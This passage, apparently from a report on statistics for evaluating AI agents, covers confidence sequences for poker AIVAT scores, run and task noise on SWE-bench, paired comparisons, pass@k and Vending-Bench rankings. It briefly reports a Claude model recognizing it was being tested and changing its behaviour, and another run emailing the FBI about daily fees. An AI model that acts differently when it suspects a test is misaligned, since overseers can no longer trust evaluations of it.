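half-width = s × √[2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α)]

where s is the standard deviation of the scores so far and ρ is a constant that sets the length at which the interval is most efficient. Li and colleagues tuned it for about 1,000 hands. With that setting, the half-width is 6.4 standard errors after 30 hands, 4.2 after 100, 3.0 after 1,000 and 3.1 after 5,000, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Permission to look at any time thus costs about 2.4 times as many hands at the most efficient length, and far more at the start.

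AV-AIVAT also lets an evaluator start with a rough value function and refit it as the results come in. The function may depend on all earlier hands, but never on the hand it is about to correct, which avoids the circularity that made every player in the Pluribus data look like a winner.

Li and colleagues tested the refitting in Leduc hold'em, where they could compute the true values. They simulated 100 matches of 8,192 hands and compared three value functions. The first was based throughout on an opponent who acts at random, the second was learned from scratch using the opponent's play in past hands, and the third was based on the opponent's actual strategy.

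| Scores | Standard deviation (chips per hand) | Median hands to reach ±0.2 chips | Median hands to reach ±0.1 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.97 | 3,760 | more than 8,192 |
| Fixed value function | 1.80 | 754 | 3,078 |
| Learned from past hands | 1.49 | 649 | 2,280 |
| True values | 1.40 | 473 | 1,786 |

Learning closed most of the gap to the true values, except when the fixed assumption about the opponent was already right and there was no gap. The learned version falls short partly because some situations are rare even in this tiny game, so the evaluator has few hands to learn from. These situations are much rarer in full hold'em, where Li and colleagues did not test refitting.

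### The 74-fold saving

The full hold'em test used matches between GTO Wizard AI and 15 configurations of language-model agents, with 4,028 to 5,000 hands each and 71,439 in total. Some configurations may share the same underlying model. The GTO Wizard platform supplied the chips won and the AIVAT score for every hand. AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of between 24 and 86, with a median of 54, compared with a factor of ten in the original benchmark. The reduction was perhaps larger because these agents followed the *PokerSkill* method and made fewer wild plays.

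Li and colleagues then shuffled the hands of each match 200 times and recorded when the interval first narrowed to ±1 big blind per hand. Uncorrected results took a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected results. To narrow the interval to ±0.5 big blinds, corrected results needed a median of 56.5 hands, while uncorrected results never reached that precision.

These targets are very coarse. One big blind per hand is 100 big blinds per 100 hands, and the best and worst models in the benchmark table differ by only 120. An interval of ±1 big blind per hand is too wide even to distinguish GPT-5.3 from the program that always folds.

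The 74-fold saving is also larger than the cut in variance can explain at this precision. No evaluation could stop before the 30th hand, so the uncorrected results must have needed at least 30 × 74, or about 2,200 hands. By the half-width formula, this implies a standard deviation of at least 15 big blinds per hand, which the 54-fold cut in variance lowers to about 2.1. At that level, the corrected interval should need about 85 hands to reach ±1, a 26-fold saving, and about 210 to reach ±0.5. The reported median of 56.5 hands is only about a quarter of those 210.

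The likely explanation is that the corrected interval often narrows too early. AIVAT greatly reduces the variation in scores on ordinary hands, but a few hands keep large scores. The largest corrected score in the data was 154 big blinds, more than 70 standard deviations, whereas the largest uncorrected result was a full stack of 200 big blinds, about 13 standard deviations. Most samples of a few dozen corrected hands contain no such extreme score, so the standard deviation computed from them is too small.

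The false-positive rates fit this explanation. When Li and colleagues shifted each agent's corrected scores to average zero and resampled them, the intervals wrongly excluded zero in 12.4% of cases on average, compared with a nominal 5%. The average across corrected and uncorrected scores was 7.1%, which implies 1.8% for the uncorrected ones. In Leduc hold'em, where results can't be nearly as extreme, the rate for corrected scores was 2.3%.

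The saving should be more reliable when the target precision is tight enough to be useful, because large scores are more likely to appear over the longer match. For ±20 big blinds per 100 hands, the same formula gives about 1,000 corrected hands and 70,000 uncorrected ones. An evaluator could also require several hundred hands before first checking the results, and measure the method's false-positive rate on earlier matches before relying on it.

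### Why the exact guarantee saves so little

Li and colleagues also computed a second confidence sequence, whose error rate is at most 5% at any length and for any distribution of scores between −B and B. With this sequence, uncorrected results took only 1.37 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach ±1 big blind.

An exact guarantee has to allow for extreme results that haven't happened yet. An agent might break even in 999 of 1,000 hands and lose its whole stack of 200 big blinds in the remaining one. It would lose 20 big blinds per 100 hands on average, but 61% of 500-hand matches would show only zeros. The results in those matches would have no variance, so the evaluator could only use the largest possible loss to judge how wrong the average might be. With stacks ten times as large, the same rare hand would lower the agent's true average by ten times as much.

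The exact sequence works like a series of bets against every candidate value of the expected score, and it discards a value once the bets against it have won enough. On a scale where the scores run from 0 to 1, the half-width is at least ln(2/α) divided by the sum of the bets. No bet may exceed 1/2, so after t hands the sum is at most t/2. Converting back to the original scale multiplies the result by 2B:

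half-width ≥ 2B × ln(2/α)/(t/2) = 4B ln(2/α)/t

With B = 200 and α = 0.05, this minimum is 2,951/t. Reaching ±1 big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, even if a perfect correction gave every hand the same score. Once the variance is low enough for this limit to apply, lowering the variance further doesn't reduce the number of hands needed. At ±0.5 the minimum is about 5,900 hands, more than any of the 15 agents played.

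Even this interval has no guarantee for the corrected scores, because nobody has shown that those scores stay between −200 and 200. The chips won do stay in that range, since a player can't win or lose more than a stack, but AIVAT adds corrections whose size depends on the value function. None of the corrected scores in the data exceeded 154, though later hands could produce larger ones.

A general limit on a hand's score is easy to derive but too large to be useful. If the values stay between −200 and 200, each correction can be as large as 400. A hand with five corrections could score up to 200 + 5 × 400 = 2,200 big blinds, which would raise the minimum for ±1 to about 32,000 hands.

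In Leduc hold'em, Li and colleagues found a tighter limit by checking every possible course of a hand. Most of the corrections cancel, leaving at most 13 chips plus 26 for each of up to four opponent actions, or 117 in total. With this limit the guarantee is exact, but after 4,000 hands the interval was still ±0.435 chips. An ordinary interval on the uncorrected results, checked only once, would have been ±0.12.

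When computed at the same stopping point, the approximate sequence would have rejected all but one of the 1,227 false reports on the simulated leaderboard. The exact sequence would have rejected them all, although its limits there came from the data. When the approximate sequence ran on its own for up to 5,000 hands, it produced false positives in 10.4% of entries. It detected a true advantage of 10 big blinds per 100 hands in 81% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands, and an advantage of 20 in all of them, after a median of 173. The exact sequence produced no false positives among the 2,000 entries without a true advantage.

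## Coding agents run ten times on the same tasks

Coding benchmarks give every agent the same list of tasks, much as duplicate poker gives both sides the same cards. Most published scores come from a single attempt at each task. The ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues shows how much such a score depends on luck.

The 500 tasks come from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified and are problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes automated tests. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models: Qwen3-32B (a general-purpose model), DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training in coding) and Devstral-2 (a larger coding model). They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are programs that carry out the model's commands and return the output, and at two temperature settings. This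 made 12 configurations, and ten runs of each on the 500 tasks made 60,000 episodes. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
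| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A single run of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation is more useful for planning, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen as runs are added. With ten runs, that gap is typically about three standard deviations.

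A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is imprecise. A measured value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.7 points. The measured standard deviation was higher at temperature zero in four of the six comparisons, but this doesn't establish that the true standard deviation was higher.

Setting the temperature to zero mainly delays the point at which runs diverge. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how a component of the web framework Django handles loops. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens, then the agent began searching for the component in one and checking the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed,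 while in the second it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for ranking the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models have seen its problems or solutions in training. The study by Bjarnason and colleagues still matters because few other agent benchmarks have had their noise measured on as large a scale.

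### Run noise and task noise

If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, the run noise in the average of N attempts is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. The task noise is τ², the variance of these probabilities across tasks. Averaging over M independently chosen tasks divides both by M, so the agent's score has

variance = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N)/M

where E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this formula and apply it again at higher levels, for example when a benchmark groups its tasks into business scenarios.

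For a single attempt per task, τ² and E[p(1 − p)] add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall success rate, so the numbers in the table are enough to separate the two. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that E[p(1 − p)] is 500 × 0.015² = 0.113, so run noise makes up half of the variance. Across the 12 configurations, its share averages 49%. The shares range from 18% to 93%, but ten runs would produce about that much scatter even if the true share were the same for every configuration. If the share is also about half for stronger models, one that solves 80% of the tasks would have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

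Evaluators can measure run noise much more precisely from the results on individual tasks than from overall scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs through 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success. One estimate of the run noise used the spread of the five overall scores, and another used the spread of the five results on each question, averaged over all questions. The estimate from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the other.

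A common mistake is to count every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That was too low for estimating how the agent would do on tasks in general, where the standard error was 7.3 points, and too high for estimating its expected score on those 20 tasks, where it was 2.0 points.

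### More runs or more tasks

Which sources of noise matter depends on the claim. If a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent does better on these 500 tasks, the tasks are fixed, so τ² drops out of the formula and enough runs can make the error as small as desired. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with published questions, where the goal is to know the answers to those questions. More often, the benchmark represents a kind of work, such as repairing software. The 500 tasks are then a sample of that work, and an error of τ/√M remains even with unlimited runs.

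If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on the fixed 500 tasks takes about nine full runs of each, or 4,500 episodes per agent.

To claim a 2-point advantage in software repair generally, the evaluator also has to allow for the advantage varying between tasks. If this variation has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it contributes 20/√500 = 0.89 points to the standard error, however many runs there are. Variation between runs contributes 1.5√(2/9) = 0.71 points with nine runs. The combined standard error is √(0.89² + 0.71²) = 1.14 points, and the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or 3.2 points.

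Getting it down to 2 points would take about 1,270 tasks with nine runs each, or roughly 11,500 episodes per agent. With one run per task, it would take about 5,200 tasks, and so 5,200 episodes. New tasks are more efficient because they reduce both task noise and run noise, while repeats reduce only run noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using every available task before adding repeats. In its example, task noise has five times the variance of run noise, and spreading 400 episodes over 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%.

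This advice assumes that tasks already exist. If writing and checking a new one costs as much as c runs, the cheapest design has

runs per task = √(c × run variance/task variance)

In the example, the run variance of a single comparison is 0.225 and the task variance is 0.04. If a new task costs as much as running both agents 20 times, the best number of runs per task is about 11. Choosing the right number of runs does not correct for unrepresentative tasks. A benchmark of small Python repairs will not show which agent is better at designing a database.

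### The same tasks as duplicate deals

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks plays the role that shared cards play in duplicate poker. To benefit from it, the evaluator has to subtract the scores task by task. Let dᵢ be the difference between the agents' average scores on task i, and d̄ the average of these differences. Miller gives the paired standard error as

paired standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²/(M(M − 1))]

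A paired test requires results for each task. Chandrahas had only overall scores for the nine language models in the reanalysed table, so had to use the less sensitive unpaired test.

As with shared deals, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it in half. (Miller's worked example reports a cut of a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

Wang measured the gain from pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, whereas an unpaired difference has twice that variance. Pairing therefore about halves the number of tasks needed, a smaller saving than the roughly fourfold one from duplicate play in limit poker. Wang explains the result with a simple statistical model in which two similar systems have the same success probability on each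 task and run noise makes up half the variance of a single attempt. Pairing then removes all the task noise but leaves the run noise.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces that remainder. Wang calculates the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them. All figures are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
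|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either method alone brings a modest gain, because the noise it doesn't reduce soon dominates. The combination works best for agents that are nearly alike. Wang compared two models that were trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) and tested on SWE-bench Verified during training. In a paired comparison, one model led by 1.7 standard errors with a single answer per task, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints. The standard error from the task noise left after pairing was only about a sixth of that from run noise.

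Tasks that share a source need a further correction. Miller's clustered version first adds up the deviations within each group of related tasks, then squares the sums:

clustered standard error = (1/M)√[Σ over groups (Σ within the group (dᵢ − d̄))²]

If the deviations in a group tend to have the same sign, their sums are large and the error grows. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary paired error. The same correction applies to a single model's score. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.9 times on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

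According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the 500 tasks come from only 12 code repositories, or about 42 tasks per repository. With the correlation of 0.04 that Qiu measured for software tasks from one repository, the design effect would be about 2.6, so the 500 tasks would measure an agent's general skill at repairing software about as precisely as 190 independent tasks. A clustered error computed from 12 groups is also rather imprecise, so adding repositories to a benchmark would help more than adding tasks from the same repositories.

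### Luck that two agents cannot share

An evaluator can deal the same cards twice, but in a coding task most of the luck arises inside the agent, and sharing the task does nothing about it. As Wang notes, two models' random draws on a given task are independent, so the variance of the difference between agents A and B is

variance = (variance of pA − pB across tasks + E[pA(1 − pA)]/N + E[pB(1 − pB)]/N)/M

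Pairing shrinks only the first term. That term is absent if the claim is about a fixed set of tasks, so the only option left is to run the agents more times on those tasks.

Sharing the random numbers between models also seems natural. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) did this with models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A common way to sample a token is to add a random number to each token's log probability and pick the token with the highest total. If two models receive the same random numbers and assign similar probabilities, they will usually pick the same token. Sharing the numbers doesn't change how either model behaves on its own, so the expected difference between them stays the same. But the models tend to be lucky on the same questions, so the comparison needed up to 75% fewer samples on tests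 of general knowledge, school mathematics and short programs.

The method requires control over the sampling software and, in its basic form, models that share a token vocabulary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues' proof that it reduces variance covers only one-token answers, under conditions such as the two models being sufficiently similar. The gain is likely to be small for agents, because once two agents have written different tokens, the same random numbers apply to different texts and no longer produce related choices. In the DeepSWE-preview runs, even two copies of the same model had typically diverged by the fifth token.

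Removing the randomness isn't a good substitute for repeated runs. Miller gives the example of a model that answers true-or-false questions, with its chance of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it would always give its likelier answer, so it would get each question either always right or always wrong. The run noise would disappear, but the task noise, which repeated runs can't reduce, would triple from 1/12 to 1/4.

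### How the split differs between benchmarks

Mustahsan and colleagues measured both kinds of noise on two other agent benchmarks. GAIA has questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning, calculation and the use of tools. FRAMES asks questions whose answers combine information from several documents. Most of the models answered every question 64 times. The researchers report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance of a single attempt that comes from differences between tasks:

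intraclass correlation = τ²/(τ² + E[p(1 − p)])

The table gives the results for two models with web search on GAIA. The run variance follows from the other two published figures.

| Level and model | Solved | Intraclass correlation | Task variance | Run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
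| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

This number is useful for planning because it is the fraction of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove. Unlimited runs would remove 70% of the variance at 0.30 but less than a quarter at 0.77, where an evaluator who wants to generalize needs more tasks. The number is also the ρ in the design effect when the same agent repeats each task. GPT-5's 3,392 episodes on Level 1, 64 attempts at each of 53 questions, are equivalent to only about 68 independent ones.

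At Level 3, GPT-5's results varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent, because they also treat the intraclass correlation as a measure of consistency. GPT-4o's intraclass correlation was low because it failed nearly every task, which left little difference between tasks. For the same reason, Mustahsan and colleagues' suggestion that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises too is doubtful. The standard error of the difference is a better guide.

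On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy and the lowest intraclass correlation. Here it did have a higher run variance than GPT-4o with search, about 0.09 compared with 0.06.

With few runs, the simple estimate is too high because each task's average still contains run noise, which makes the tasks look more different than they are. For GPT-4o at Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Wang corrects for this noise by subtracting the estimated run variance divided by the number of runs. In a test with five answers per question on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, uncorrected estimates of the paired task noise were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

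### Graders and computers

A grader that marks the same work differently on different occasions adds variation between runs that has nothing to do with the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues had a language model decide whether each answer was correct and did not check its consistency, so any inconsistency in its grading counts as variation in the agent. An evaluator can measure grader noise separately by grading a sample of saved answers several times and calculating the variance among grades for the same answer.

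Comparing the outcome with a stored solution avoids this. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, compares the final state of a simulated device with the expected one and also uses language models to judge the conversation. But another language model plays the user, and its choices add further run noise that two agents can't share.

Other graders make the same mistake every time, so repeated runs can't reveal it. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that solves such a task correctly may be marked wrong in all ten runs and appear consistently unable to solve it. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also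 broken. After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, revised 28 tasks, agents began to solve several previously unsolved ones.

The computer that runs the agent also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares results for the same Claude model, scaffold and Terminal-Bench tasks under six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, and failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. Up to three times the recommended resources, these failures became rarer without a clear change in the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6. The additional resources let the agent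 install large software packages or run demanding tests, so the tasks themselves became easier.

On 227 SWE-bench tasks, each attempted ten times, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. It has also seen success rates change with the time of day, but has not measured the effect.

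If one agent always runs on the larger machine, the comparison is biased, and more runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. The evaluator should give both agents the same resources and alternate between them on the same machines, so that slow hours affect both. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose the resources for each task in version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

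### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Repeated runs also make it possible to estimate quantities other than the average success rate. One is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Another is pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Benchmarks report the average success rate over all tasks. One agent might have a 50% chance of solving each task, while another always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a success rate of 50%. With five attempts per task, the first agent has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the second has 50% on both.

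To estimate these from m runs with c successes, the evaluator considers every possible choice of k runs. The estimate of pass@k is the fraction of choices with at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the fraction with only successes:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k estimate = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. If an agent solved a task in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%. Simply squaring the observed rate of 30% would give 9%, which is too high on average because it allows the same lucky run to count twice.

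In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of only 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.5% per attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k and pass^k optimistic and pessimistic bounds, but they are not the ends of a confidence interval. Each has its own run noise and task noise. More runs would make each estimate more precise without bringing the two closer together.

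Pass@k suits a task whose result is easy to check, because the user can discard failures, and pass^k suits a service that has to work every time. The choice of k can also change the outcome of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks in five areas. The success rate of a single attempt rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the area, but the difference in pass@5 was not significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve. An evaluator who picked k after seeing these results could report a clear improvement or none at all, so k belongs in the plan fixed before the first episode.

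## Simulated businesses and trading contests with a handful of runs

Coding benchmarks use hundreds of short tasks. Some evaluators instead ask an agent to grow a sum of money over a long period. An episode of this kind can cost hundreds of dollars or last for weeks, so each model gets only a few, and a single lucky or disastrous one can decide its score.

### Vending-Bench and its ranking

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports five runs per model on the first version of the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried once, but the model ended above its starting balance in only three of its five runs.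 In its shortest run, it tried to stock goods that had not arrived yet, concluded that the business had failed and emailed the FBI about the daily fees.

Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without making a sale, so they can't have ended above $500. The fifth run raised the average to $572.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and counts only the final bank balance. It adds suppliers who cheat or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run ends early if the model can't pay the daily fee for more than 10 days in a row. The table shows average results over five runs for each of the top six models, as ranked before Andon Labs added three newer ones on 24 September 2026. The published ± figures could be standard deviations of single runs or standard errors of the averages, so the last two columns give each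 model's lead over the next one under each reading.

| Model | Average balance | Lead in standard errors, if ± is a standard deviation | Lead in standard errors, if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
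| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± 1,084 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Five runs per model give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a lead must be at least 2.3 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to be significant. Only the first-place model's lead is that large, and only if the ± figures are standard deviations. They probably are, because the charts in the original paper show standard deviations. If they are standard errors, even Opus 5's lead over the tenth model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is not significant.

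On the likelier reading, a typical standard deviation is about $1,300, and five runs of each model give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about $2,600 or more. Detecting the $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 would take roughly 750 runs of each. At $476 per run, the cost for the later Claude Opus 5.5, that would be about $360,000 per model.

The newer models had six runs each. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5, and calls this the first time a Grok model has beaten the newest Claude Opus. If their runs vary as much as those of the earlier models, Grok's lead over Opus is only about 1.7 standard errors. GPT-6 Sol also won three of four games in which the three models ran competing machines at the same location. If the three models were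 equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games a third of the time.

A run costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so running both models equally often is a poor use of money. If the two models' results vary equally, the most precise comparison for a given budget makes each model's number of runs proportional to 1/√cost, which here means 2.8 runs of Sol for every run of Astra. Four runs of Astra and fourteen of Sol would cost about as much as the actual five of Astra and six of Sol, and would cut the variance of the estimated difference between the models by 12%.

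By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, $970 more than GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs reported that the Claude model recognized that it was being tested and remembered the benchmark's paper. It suspected that supplier failures and complaints were staged, placed only small orders and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution. More runs wouldn't remove that part, because the model would presumably recognize the test in those too.

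### Mean, median or growth rate

Money is a difficult score to average over a few runs because gains can compound. Suppose a trading agent starts with $10,000 and each week either gains 50% or loses 40%, with equal probability. Its expected balance grows by 5% a week, reaching about $126,000 after a year. But a gain followed by a loss multiplies the balance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median balance after a year is only about $650. About 6% of runs reach the expected balance. Five runs will usually include none of these, and the evaluator would then badly underestimate the expected balance and calculate too small a standard error.

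The mean is still the right score for someone who runs many copies of the agent and adds up the profits. The median describes what a single user can typically expect, but it doesn't reflect how bad the worst runs are. An agent that goes bankrupt in two runs out of five can have the same median as one that never does.

A logarithmic score averages ln(final balance/starting balance) over the runs. It measures the growth rate of continually reinvested money, and converting it back to dollars gives the geometric mean. In the example, the average logarithm per week is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.053, so reinvested money shrinks by about 5% a week.

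Andon Labs lets readers switch its ranking between the arithmetic and the geometric mean. The geometric mean penalizes bankruptcy heavily. If four runs end with $15,000 and one with $1, the arithmetic mean is $12,000, the median $15,000 and the geometric mean $2,200. If the evaluator counts every balance below $100 as $100, the geometric mean rises to $5,500. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the evaluator needs such a floor and has to choose it in advance. Averaging logarithms suits trading better than vending, because a trader with twice the money can place bets twice as large, whereas a vending machine has a limited number of slots however rich its owner is.

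Bankruptcy is a problem for every score when runs are few, because a bankrupt agent cannot recover in later months. An agent that goes bankrupt in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of surviving all five runs, and if it does, its results will look good and consistent.

Andon Labs has also tried the idea with real money, giving each of three models $1,000 for each of five businesses. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), the agents had to deliver within 24 hours and were not allowed to contact potential customers uninvited. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result of every business, so readers can compute all three scores. The table gives the geometric mean as the change in a balance of $1,000.

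| Model | Profit of each business ($) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −18, −30, −64, −81, −254 | −89 | −64 | −94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −95, −104, −134, −177, −503 | −203 | −134 | −221 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −130, −265, −273, −303, −311 | −256 | −273 | −259 |

The models rank in the same order on all three scores, but Astra's lead over Fable is only 1.3 standard errors. One business, which sold funeral programmes, caused half of Fable's loss, although Faisal reports that it also brought in the most revenue. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and Astra made none. An agent that left its money in the bank would have beaten all three models, so a 77-hour test mostly rewards not spending on advertising. More businesses per model would make these averages more precise, but only a longer test could show whether the advertising pays off.

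### Alpha Arena

In Alpha Arena, the research company Nof1 had language models trade in a live market. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that models soon absorb fixed test questions in training, and asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 and, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, traded perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. These contracts track a cryptocurrency's price and have no expiry date. Traders can use them to bet on rising or falling prices with more money than they have.

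All models worked from the same set of prompts for just over a fortnight, as Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports. The season ended on 3 November 2025 with these balances, from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
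| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The ranking depended heavily on the closing date. At one point Datawallet reported DeepSeek in the lead with a gain of 46% and GPT-5 down 75%. GPT-5 would have needed to quadruple its remaining money to break even.

Each model traded a single account, so the results don't directly measure how much performance varies between runs of the same model. A second copy of Qwen3 Max might have lost money over the same two weeks.

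Nof1 then launched "Season 1.5" with $320,000. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* describes several competitions, two additional models and trading in US shares. Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day with an average profit of just over $500, which is very little evidence of skill.

### How many years a trading result needs

A trader's excess return is the return above a benchmark, such as simply holding the market. Let μ be its yearly average, σ its standard deviation over a year, and S = μ/σ. Investors call S the information ratio. After T years, the estimated average has a standard error of σ/√T, so the true excess return amounts to

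μ/(σ/√T) = S√T standard errors

Setting this equal to 1.96 gives

T = (1.96/S)²

As in the sample-size rule, replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives the time needed for 80% power.

| Yearly ratio S | Years until the true excess return equals 1.96 standard errors | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
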